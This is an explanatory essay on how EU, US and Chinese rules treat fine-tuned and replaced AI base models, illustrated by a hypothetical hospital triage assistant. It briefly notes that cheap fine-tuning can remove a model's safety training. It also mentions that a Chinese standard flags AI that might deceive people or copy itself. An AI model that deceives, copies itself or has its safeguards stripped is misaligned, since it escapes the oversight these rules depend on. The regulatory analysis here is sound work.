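### The one-third rule for fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a builder might become the provider of a new base model. The AI Act does not specify who is responsible in that case, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). But under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a builder becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

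For a model trained with 10^25 arithmetic operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. Suppose the triage company fine-tunes such a model, which has 100 billion parameters, on 100,000 nurses' notes. Each note contains 500 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. A standard estimate allows six operations per parameter for every token:

6 × 10^11 × (5 × 10^7) = 3 × 10^19

The company would have used less than 0.001% of the threshold amount, and would need about 11 billion notes to reach it.

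Builders often do not know how much computing power the developer used. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the guidelines supply a substitute threshold if a builder cannot reasonably be expected to know or estimate the figure. This threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

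| Original model | Threshold if the builder knows the original figure | Threshold if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk, trained with 10^26 operations | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Systemic risk, trained with 10^25 operations | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| No systemic risk, trained with 10^24 operations | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

The rule can therefore be stricter for builders who don't know the figure, which gives them a reason to ask the developer for it. If the developer refuses, builders can estimate it from the hardware or the model's design, using methods in an annex to the guidelines.

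The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave the same rule in April 2026. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It set the threshold high to exclude most fine-tuning and expected few modifications at the time to reach it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general-purpose AI guidelines* reported that an earlier draft had put the threshold at about 3 × 10^21 operations. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is about a thousandth of the final threshold.

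A builder that crosses the threshold must document its own changes and the new training data, but not the whole model.

### Computing power as a guide to risk

Computing power is a useful measure because a builder can calculate it before starting and an inspector can check it afterwards. But changes that use little of it can still improve a model a great deal. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* cites research by Davidson and colleagues on cheap ways to improve a finished model. Most of the methods they studied raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training.

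If computing power is proportional to cost, a builder could use 10^23 operations on a model trained with 10^25 and get a result that would otherwise have required 5 × 10^25. The builder would have used only about 3% of the threshold amount. Fine-tuning can also cheaply weaken a model's safety training, sometimes by accident.

Large changes to a model can be harmless. For example, a publisher that trained a model further on a huge archive of translated novels might cross the threshold for new approval without making the model more dangerous.

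These errors matter little while companies that cross the threshold only have to complete paperwork. They would be serious if a central AI body used the same threshold to decide which modified models needed new approval, because a company could remove a model's safeguards and stay far below the threshold.

### Rules for companies that modify models

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, which Cambridge University Press published in August 2025, considers what governments could do about such companies. Markus Anderljung, one of its three authors, also led the 2023 paper that made the case for licensing frontier models.

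Governments could regulate the modifiers directly, which would let a regulator act against a company that had made a model dangerous. But there are many modifiers. The model-hosting site Hugging Face had more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently altered versions of others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Many modifiers are small, and they may not know enough about the original model to notice that they have damaged its safeguards.

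A law could instead require the base-model developer to guard against modifications. The developer might check who its customers are, restrict the changes they can make and leave a margin of safety in its own tests. Suppose a model that scores 70 on some test is too dangerous to release, and fine-tuning usually adds 10 points. The developer would then have to keep its own model below 60. But developers might ban modifications altogether or monitor customers closely, and the regulator could not act directly against a customer who evaded the restrictions.

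The lightest approach relies on voluntary guidance and existing liability law. It requires no new regime, but small companies may ignore the guidance, and an injured person may struggle to prove that a modification caused the harm.

The article recommends publishing guidance now. Governments that regulate base-model developers should also require them to account for likely modifications. Governments should then watch for harm from modified models before deciding whether to regulate the modifiers. Verified cases of such harm were "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because the causal link is hard to prove.

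If direct rules become necessary, the article suggests applying them only to modified versions of models that the government already regulates. They would cover a company that knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or that had other reasons to think the risk might now be unacceptable. Those reasons could include a warning from the developer, much better performance at tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of computing power. The company would have to register and show either that its changes had not made the risk unacceptable or that it had dealt with the risk.

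This test is more closely tied to danger than the one-third rule, because computing power is only one of several signs it uses. Ordinary fine-tuning on nurses' notes would probably not trigger it, though a device regulator would still judge the effect on patients. The test's weakness is that the company has to judge its own work, so a builder that accidentally damaged the safeguards and never checked might not know that the rules applied to it.

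### Updates by the base-model developer

The one-third rule applies only to companies that modify someone else's model. When the original developer trains its model further, EU guidelines treat the result as the same model, however much computing power the developer uses, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The developer must keep its documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk.

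A central body that approved models before release should not copy this rule, because a single approval would then cover every later version. It could instead require the developer to repeat the tests for dangerous abilities before each release. It would also need an exception for urgent repairs, so that a developer that discovered a way around its safeguards could fix the flaw without waiting for permission.

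A repair that protects the general public can still harm a particular product. For example, making the model more cautious about overdoses can make the triage assistant worse at handling poisoned patients. The developer cannot test every product for this, so each builder has to test its own.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper covers three sources of change: the device maker, a third-party model developer, and a model that continues to evolve in use. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency is considering a range of requirements for device makers, from keeping an internal record of a change to getting the FDA's authorisation before making it.

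### Getting approval for changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a device maker make changes that the FDA has already accepted without filing a new application. The first plans appeared in 2020, according to Covington, and Congress confirmed the FDA's power to authorise them in 2022. A plan can cover any kind of device, but the changes must keep the device within its intended use. The agency published guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

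FDA official Jessica Paulsen described the three parts of a plan to the agency's advisers in November 2024, according to the FDA's transcript. The right-hand column applies them to the triage assistant.

| Part of the plan | What the triage company might write |
|---|---|
| Description of the changes | It may replace the model with the same developer's next version and adjust the instructions to suit it |
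| Protocol for making and testing them | The new version must miss no more than 36 of 300 past emergencies; the approved version missed 30 |
| Assessment of their impact | The new version may miss different patients, so a clinician will review every emergency that only the old version caught |

If the 300 cases are a fair sample, a new version that still misses 10 per cent of emergencies will stay within the limit of 36 misses about nine times in ten, and one that misses 15 per cent will do so about one time in twelve. A lower limit would reject more of the worse versions, but also more that were just as good as the original. The plan would also need a limit on false alarms, because otherwise a version that marked every patient as urgent would pass.

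A device maker that controls its own model can apply again when it is ready. Qure.ai, whose software reads chest X-rays, replaced an important part of its model with a newer design and obtained FDA clearance in January 2026, according to Innolitics. The triage company cannot choose when to apply if the developer sets the date of the change.

A plan that works for one product can also disrupt another. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. The maker of the first system updates it under an approved plan, and its estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. But the maker of the alarm system tested it with the old estimates, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither product has necessarily undergone a substantial modification,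 so the law may not require anyone to assess the two together.

### Why generative AI is hard to plan for

The FDA has not ruled out change plans for generative AI, but it doubts that makers can specify every change in advance. Paulsen told the advisers that a plan must describe specific changes that the maker can test, then asked how specific it could be for a model that keeps adapting. The agency was also unsure what limits to put on automatic updates. As of its 2024 briefing, the FDA had never authorised an AI device with an "unlocked" model, one that could keep learning after sale.

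The problem is worse when the model comes from another company. The triage company can state that it will adopt the next version, but it does not know what the developer will change. The effects of a change are also hard to predict. A small change to a generative model could affect its advice, its tone and whether it answers, whereas a program that measures tumours has one kind of output.

Performance can also drift without any distinct change. Lenz points out that FDA quality rules require a maker to recheck a device after a design change, so gradual drift may not trigger a check.

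The 2026 paper therefore considers re-benchmarking, in which the maker repeats the original tests and compares the results with the original pass marks. The maker would do this on a fixed schedule and after events such as a change of underlying model, according to the law firm WSGR. A change plan could then contain less detail about what will change and more about the tests that the changed device must pass.

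This is a sensible response to changes the builder cannot foresee, but passing the tests becomes weaker evidence if the company reuses the same cases. Each time the company adjusts the instructions to catch a few missed emergencies, it fits the assistant more closely to those 300 patients. The FDA has asked whether independent organisations could keep test cases that device makers never see, which would largely prevent this.

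### The triage assistant's model is retired

Suppose the developer announces that it will retire the triage assistant's model in 60 days, the minimum notice Anthropic promises for its public models. The FDA has approved the change plan described above.

1. In the first week, the triage company runs the successor on the 300 past emergencies. It misses 48, so it fails.
2. Over the next three weeks, the company rewrites its instructions for the new model. It then tests the result on 300 emergencies that it had kept aside, and the new version misses 33.
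3. A clinician reviews the emergencies that only the old version caught and finds no pattern, such as a concentration of women with chest pain.
4. The company switches to the new model, updates the label and tells the hospitals what has changed. It does not need a new application, because the plan covered both the model and the instructions.

If the company had no plan, or its plan covered only the instructions, it would have to apply to the FDA after about 30 days of work. Innolitics, which sells help with such applications, says it has obtained clearances in as little as three months. Even at that speed, the old model would disappear about two months before the company could use the new one. Nurses would have to work without the assistant, or the company would have to use a version the FDA had not approved.

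The company can reduce this danger before signing a contract with the developer. It could negotiate longer notice, or include a second developer's model in its original application as a reserve. Innolitics advises device makers to ask for version pinning, a promise to keep serving the same version. Pinning only postpones a replacement, because the developer will eventually retire the version.

A replacement without notice is more dangerous because the company may not know it has to test anything. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether running a standard test every night would be enough to detect one. The agency asked the whole industry a similar question in its 2026 paper. A nightly test would limit how long a large change could go unnoticed, but it might miss a small change that affected only rare types of patients.

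In the EU, the outcome would depend on whether the first conformity assessment had foreseen the replacement. If it had not, and the new model affected the assistant's accuracy, the company would probably need a new assessment. Schnurr says the guidelines should settle what happens when a vendor replaces the underlying model, among other cases. Under the law, a third party that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider. A builder might argue that a developer that changes its hosted model has substantially modified every high-risk product built on it. Developers would surely dispute this, since they may not know those products exist.

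### Models that builders can freeze but regulators cannot recall

If the triage company had built its assistant on an open-weight model, it could keep using the approved version indefinitely, and the FDA could check that the model file hadn't changed. Approval would therefore suit an open-weight model better than a hosted model that its developer keeps updating.

But a hospital's circumstances can change even when the model is frozen. Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego Health told the FDA's 2024 meeting about software that looked for signs of Covid pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the summer of 2020, it led to a different clinical decision for one in five of the patients who had an X-ray, mostly about whether to test them for the virus. By the autumn, tests were widely available and the software had become less useful, so the hospital stopped using it before the end of the year. A frozen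 triage assistant would likewise need periodic checks that it was still useful.

Freezing also means that the company does not receive repairs automatically. If researchers find a fault in the model, the developer can publish a repaired version, but each builder has to decide whether to adopt it. To do so, the triage company would have to test the new version under its change plan or apply for a new approval, and a company in financial trouble might do neither.

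A device regulator can still deal with this, because the triage company and its hospitals are easy to find. It can order them to stop using the assistant, even if copies of the model remain on their computers. A central AI body cannot do the same for the model itself, because its orders cannot reach every copy.

Modification of open models is also harder to control. Many of the duties that *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* considers for base-model developers are impractical when the model is open. But a builder with the weights may be better able to find and correct risks in its own version than one that can only send text to a hosted model.

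Before release, the central body would therefore have to test an open-weight model without its safeguards and after the kinds of fine-tuning that users are likely to try, and require a wider margin of safety. In the earlier example, a developer had to keep its model below 60 because fine-tuning usually added 10 points. If someone found a method that added 20, the developer of a hosted model could withdraw access, but the central body would have to allow for such methods before approving an open-weight model, and might refuse one that scored 55.

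## How the European Union and China divide authority

The European Union and China each have a central authority for base models, but only China makes companies wait for a decision. An EU developer can release a base model without permission, although some products built on it need an outside assessor's approval before they can be sold. In China, a company must pass a government review before offering the public a service such as a chatbot. A product that only calls the chatbot's model goes through a lighter procedure.

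### EU base models: supervision without approval

The EU AI Act requires base-model developers to document their models and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission that they are building such a model, then assess and reduce its systemic risks. They do not have to wait for the Commission's reply before releasing it.

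The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office can request information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It prefers to start with technical discussions and will use these powers if the discussions are not enough.

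A model can therefore go on the market even if evidence is missing, which an approval rule would prevent. If a developer has only superficially tested its new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, it can still sell the model while the AI Office asks for better tests, and the office needs grounds to stop the sale.

### Which applications need an outside assessor

The Act is stricter about high-risk applications, whose providers must complete a conformity assessment before sale. An application can be high-risk because of its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives the examples of sorting job applicants, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. An application can also be high-risk because it is a product that already needs outside assessment under another EU law, such as a medical device, or because it helps keep such a product safe.

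These rules were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment was published on 24 July and took effect three days later, less than a week before the first original deadline, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

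| High-risk application | Who assesses it before sale | When the rules start |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring, exams and credit | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, which identify or categorise people by their bodies or infer their emotions | An outside body, unless the provider has fully applied official technical standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often an outside body | 2 August 2028 |

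The outside assessor, called a notified body, is usually a private organisation that a national authority has accredited. Where the law requires its certificate, the assessment works as pre-market approval, whereas a provider of hiring software only has to sign a declaration.

Under the amendments, the Commission will add AI requirements to the existing rules for industrial machinery, so manufacturers will mostly follow those rules instead of the AI Act.

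Applications already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption gives a company a reason to launch its hiring software in November 2027 and then change it as little as possible, even if a newer base model would make fewer mistakes.

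### When the model's developer also sells the application

National authorities supervise most applications after sale. The AI Office alone supervises an application if the same company or corporate group developed both the application and its base model. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. This arrangement prevents one authority from examining a chatbot while another examines the model inside it.

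The amendments leave four kinds of application with national authorities even when the model's developer made them:

- regulated products, including medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply
- certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide
- systems for the administration of justice.

*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that national authorities will supervise these exceptions. The exceptions preserve some of the sector expertise that Stein and Dunlop wanted for risky uses.

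The seller can therefore determine the supervisor, as four products show.

| Product | Supervisor if the model's developer sells it | Supervisor if an independent builder sells it |
|---|---|---|
| Triage assistant | National authority | National authority |
| Software that balances an electricity grid | National authority | National authority |
| Software that ranks job applicants | AI Office | National authority |
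| Software that identifies faces in a crowd | AI Office | National authority |

The final text also makes the Commission responsible for any outside assessment that an application under the AI Office's exclusive supervision needs before sale. In practice, this role is small. Among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems can currently need an outside assessor, and the law generally leaves regulated products to national authorities.

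The Commission must entrust any assessment of a biometric system to a notified body, which acts on its behalf and which the developer pays directly. If the body does poor work, the Commission can immediately withdraw the task. A developer selling face-recognition software built on its own model might need approval in the Commission's name for the software, but it could still release the model without approval.

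### The same triage assistant from two sellers

Suppose a base-model developer sells a triage assistant, and an independent company sells an identical one built on the same model. EU device law requires a notified body to assess software that informs treatment decisions, and puts the software in a higher risk class if an error could kill someone. Both sellers would therefore need a certificate.

Emergency triage is also on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. To avoid a double procedure, the amendments require companies in this position to follow the medical-device procedure, which will include the AI Act's requirements. The amendments do not expressly settle which starting date applies to a product that is high-risk on both grounds, so a cautious company would prepare for December 2027 rather than August 2028.

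The two products would go through the same stages:

1. The developer releases the base model. The AI Office supervises it but has not approved it.
2. Each seller applies to a notified body for medical devices. They may choose different bodies.
3. The body examines the assistant and the seller's quality system, then decides whether to issue a certificate.
4. Once hospitals are using the assistants, national authorities supervise both sellers.

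The sellers have the same legal duties but different evidence. The developer can show the notified body its own test results and explain a strange answer by looking at how it trained the model. The independent company must rely on the documentation and written agreement that the Act entitles it to. One assistant could therefore be certified and the other not, even though the two would behave identically with every patient.

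Each seller of software that ranks job applicants would assess its own product, but the AI Office would supervise the developer and a national authority would supervise the independent company. If the shared model made both products reject older applicants, the two authorities would investigate the same fault under the same law.

A national authority that suspects the developer can ask the AI Office to investigate. The office has up to four months to say whether it will act, and the investigation may take much longer. The national authority still supervises employers that misuse the developer's software, so a single complaint about hiring could require both it and the office to decide whether the product or its use was at fault.

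### First enforcement and the shortage of staff

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

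The EU sent requests for information to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen did not name the recipients but said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the Commission had not previously mentioned a possible recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. Such a threat may make developers more careful, but the AI Office needs enough experts to know when to carry it out.

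The EU's AI Office has few people to evaluate models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible had 36 people when enforcement began. If the office wrote to only three dozen companies, the unit would have one person for each. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in two units, one for regulation and compliance and the other for the most advanced models. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027, and a panel of 60 independent experts advises it.

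The think tank Pour Demain has recommended that at least 160 people supervise base models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Britain's nuclear regulator, one of the regulators on which Stein and Dunlop based their central body, has about 700 staff. The amendments require the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources, but the amount depends on the EU's normal budget process.

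National authorities are behind schedule too. 高, citing the European Parliament's think tank, reports that only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission about their single point of contact by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. A national authority needs this contact point to send a request to the AI Office, so the delay affects cooperation with the Office as well as supervision within each country.

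Notified bodies also face a shortage of experts. To assess the triage assistant, a body needs people who understand both emergency medicine and generative AI. The new accreditation system for these bodies has separate codes for product type and technology. This should stop an expert in heart valves from assessing a language model without the right skills, but it may also leave very few bodies qualified under both kinds of code.

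Bodies already accredited for medical devices may temporarily assess the AI requirements if national authorities have checked certain aspects of their competence. They must apply for accreditation under the AI Act within 18 months of the amendments taking effect. That deadline falls in late January 2028, only about six months before the Act's rules for medical devices start. The Commission will also use notified bodies for its own assessments, so its new role does not add to the supply of assessors.

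### China's filing and registration procedures

China's Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* in July 2023. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

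For a public chatbot, the procedure that Chinese law calls a filing works much like pre-market approval, because the provider has to submit evidence and obtain a filing number, not just notify the regulator. The provider applies through the cyberspace office in its province, and the national administration completes the filing.

An application that directly calls an already filed model can go through a lighter registration with the local cyberspace office, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's January 2025 notice of filed services. Under an April 2024 notice, the application must also display the name and filing number of the model it uses.

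China's procedure depends mainly on how much the builder changes the model, while the EU's depends mainly on what the product is for. Suppose two companies want to offer a symptom checker for home use in China. The company that developed the base model would file the model's service nationally. An independent company that only added instructions and an interface could register its product locally. If it fine-tuned the model on medical records, it would generally have to make its own filing, because it would no longer be using the filed model unchanged.

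By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration had filed 302 services, 238 of them that year, and local offices had registered 105 applications. By 1 November 2025, filings had doubled to 611 and registrations had almost tripled to 306.

Filings outnumbered registrations, even though many products can use one base model, because a filing covers a service and many companies file specialised versions of models that others developed. The totals leave out software that companies use only internally, and they cannot show how many applications should have registered but did not.

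### What Chinese reviewers look for

*Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, which a national standards committee published in February 2024, sets out the evidence that providers need. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

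The first group includes content that calls for overthrowing the state or the socialist system, damages the country's image, or encourages separatism. It also covers terrorism, violence and obscenity. The review therefore combines political censorship with checks that many governments would consider ordinary product safety.

The provider can run the tests itself or hire an outside organisation.

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
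|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

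The last test prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. Some of its questions concern China's political system, history and culture, so a provider has to train the model to discuss these subjects acceptably.

With fixed pass marks, a developer knows what it has to prove, which answers one objection to requiring approval for base models. But pass marks are useful only for the risks they measure. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. That may be tolerable if the answers are mildly biased, but not if one of them is a workable recipe for a pathogen.

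The document tells providers to pay attention to malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but it sets no pass mark for any of them. On the dangers that led Anderljung and colleagues to propose licensing, its requirements therefore provide much weaker evidence than a test involving an attack on a realistic network, such as the one by Britain's AI Security Institute.

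Medical accuracy also gets little attention. The question bank should contain at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk, but only about 20 on each of the others, including inaccurate answers in medicine and other sensitive fields. Twenty questions could reveal a model that was very bad at medicine, but a company would need hundreds of real emergency cases to establish how many heart attacks a triage assistant would miss.

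### How far China has a two-stage approval

China comes closer than the EU to a compulsory review of base models. A company there can build on a filed model without repeating the whole review, much as Stein and Dunlop proposed. Under the 2024 requirements, companies that use another developer's base model must choose a filed one.

But registration is a poor match for their second approval. The same network of cyberspace offices handles both filing and registration, and registration mainly records which filed model the product uses. It does not require a specialist in hiring, banking or medicine to judge whether the product suits its purpose. Someone could register a symptom checker without a clinical study, unless another law required one.

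The Interim Measures also require providers to obtain any licence that other laws call for. The National Medical Products Administration regulates medical devices. Its 2021 guidance puts new kinds of software that help doctors make decisions in Class III, the riskiest class, which requires the national agency's approval. Software that only processes or measures data generally falls into Class II, which provincial authorities handle for domestic products.

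Under the guidance, whether software counts as a medical device also depends on where its data comes from. Software that analyses readings from a medical device, such as a heart monitor, can qualify, but software that works only with patients' descriptions of their symptoms or the written conclusions of earlier tests does not. A triage assistant that reads vital signs from monitors might therefore need approval, while one that reads only the nurse's notes might not, even if it made the same mistakes.

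The hypothetical assistant might also escape the Cyberspace Administration's review, because the Interim Measures exclude AI that organisations use without offering it to the public, and only the hospital's nurses would use the assistant. If it fell outside the definition of a medical device too, no authority would have to approve either the model for this purpose or the assistant. The assistant would then face fewer checks before launch than a chatbot that told patients at home to see a doctor, even though it would decide who waited in an emergency department.

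China's cyberspace regulator reviews public AI services and has a shorter procedure for products that rely on a reviewed service. Some medical software also needs approval from its sector regulator. That approval is a separate procedure rather than a second stage of the cyberspace review, and a risky product can fall outside both.

### Duplicate reviews and conflicting decisions

The EU amendments are meant to reduce duplication between the AI Act and product laws. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must identify AI Act requirements that can be set aside because another law already offers the same protection. A notified body seeking accreditation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit a single application if the product law provides for one.

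Under these changes, several notified bodies can still examine the same base model inside different triage assistants. One might find that the model overlooks facts in long notes and require a repair, while another issues a certificate. The AI Office may already have tested the model, but the amendments do not make its findings part of a device assessment.

China avoids some of this repetition by letting builders rely on a filed model. This saves little work for builders of medical software, because the cyberspace review and the device review examine very different things. A good score on political questions, for example, would not help the medical regulator judge an assistant's advice about strokes.

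Decisions can also conflict even when both authorities are right. If the AI Office made a developer restrict a model's answers about poisons, a triage assistant built on that model could become worse at handling poisoned patients, even though a notified body had already certified it.

The AI Office would need to know about the triage assistant to take this into account. The amendments require the office to notify the relevant national authority before it restricts or recalls an application under its supervision, but add no equivalent duty for base models. Requiring the office to consult regulators in sectors that depend on a model, except in an emergency, would reveal such conflicts before hospitals noticed them.

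### What happens to products when a base model is withdrawn

Withdrawing a base model can disable many approved products at once. For applications, the AI Act distinguishes a withdrawal, which prevents further supply, from a recall, which can take systems already in use out of service. These terms are less clear for a model that customers reach over the internet. A withdrawal might only stop the developer from accepting new customers, or it might immediately cut off existing ones, such as the triage company.

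An immediate shutdown could harm patients. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 hospitals use triage assistants built on the model and each sees 150 emergency patients a day. If testing a replacement takes 30 days, nurses will assess 180,000 patients without the assistant. If 3 per cent of those patients have a time-critical condition, 5,400 will be emergencies. If nurses miss 4 per cent of emergencies on their own and 2 per cent with the assistant, the shutdown would lead to 108 additional missed emergencies. Any delay for a new certificate would add to that number.

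Those losses might still be worth accepting, depending on why the authority acted. If criminals were using the model to attack power companies, the AI Office could order the developer to cut off the public at once but keep serving identified hospitals for a limited time, since the triage company would not be the source of the danger. If the model had started to mistake strokes for migraines, the hospitals should stop using it first, while a company that used it to write newsletters could safely continue.

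An authority can make these distinctions only if it knows which products depend on the model. China requires applications to display the filed model's name and number, which helps officials start identifying these products. The EU has no comparable rule covering every application, and the model's developer often cannot provide a list of the products that use it.

A reserve model would shorten the interruption, but a small company may not be able to afford one. It would also help little if it came from the same developer and the authority suspected a fault in all that developer's models. Hospitals can make sure that nurses still practise triage without the assistant.

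If the model were open-weight, hospitals would avoid the sudden shutdown, because the AI Office's order to the developer would not disable the hospitals' copies. If the model were dangerous to patients, the national device authority would have to act against the assistant, and it might first have to learn of the danger from the AI Office.
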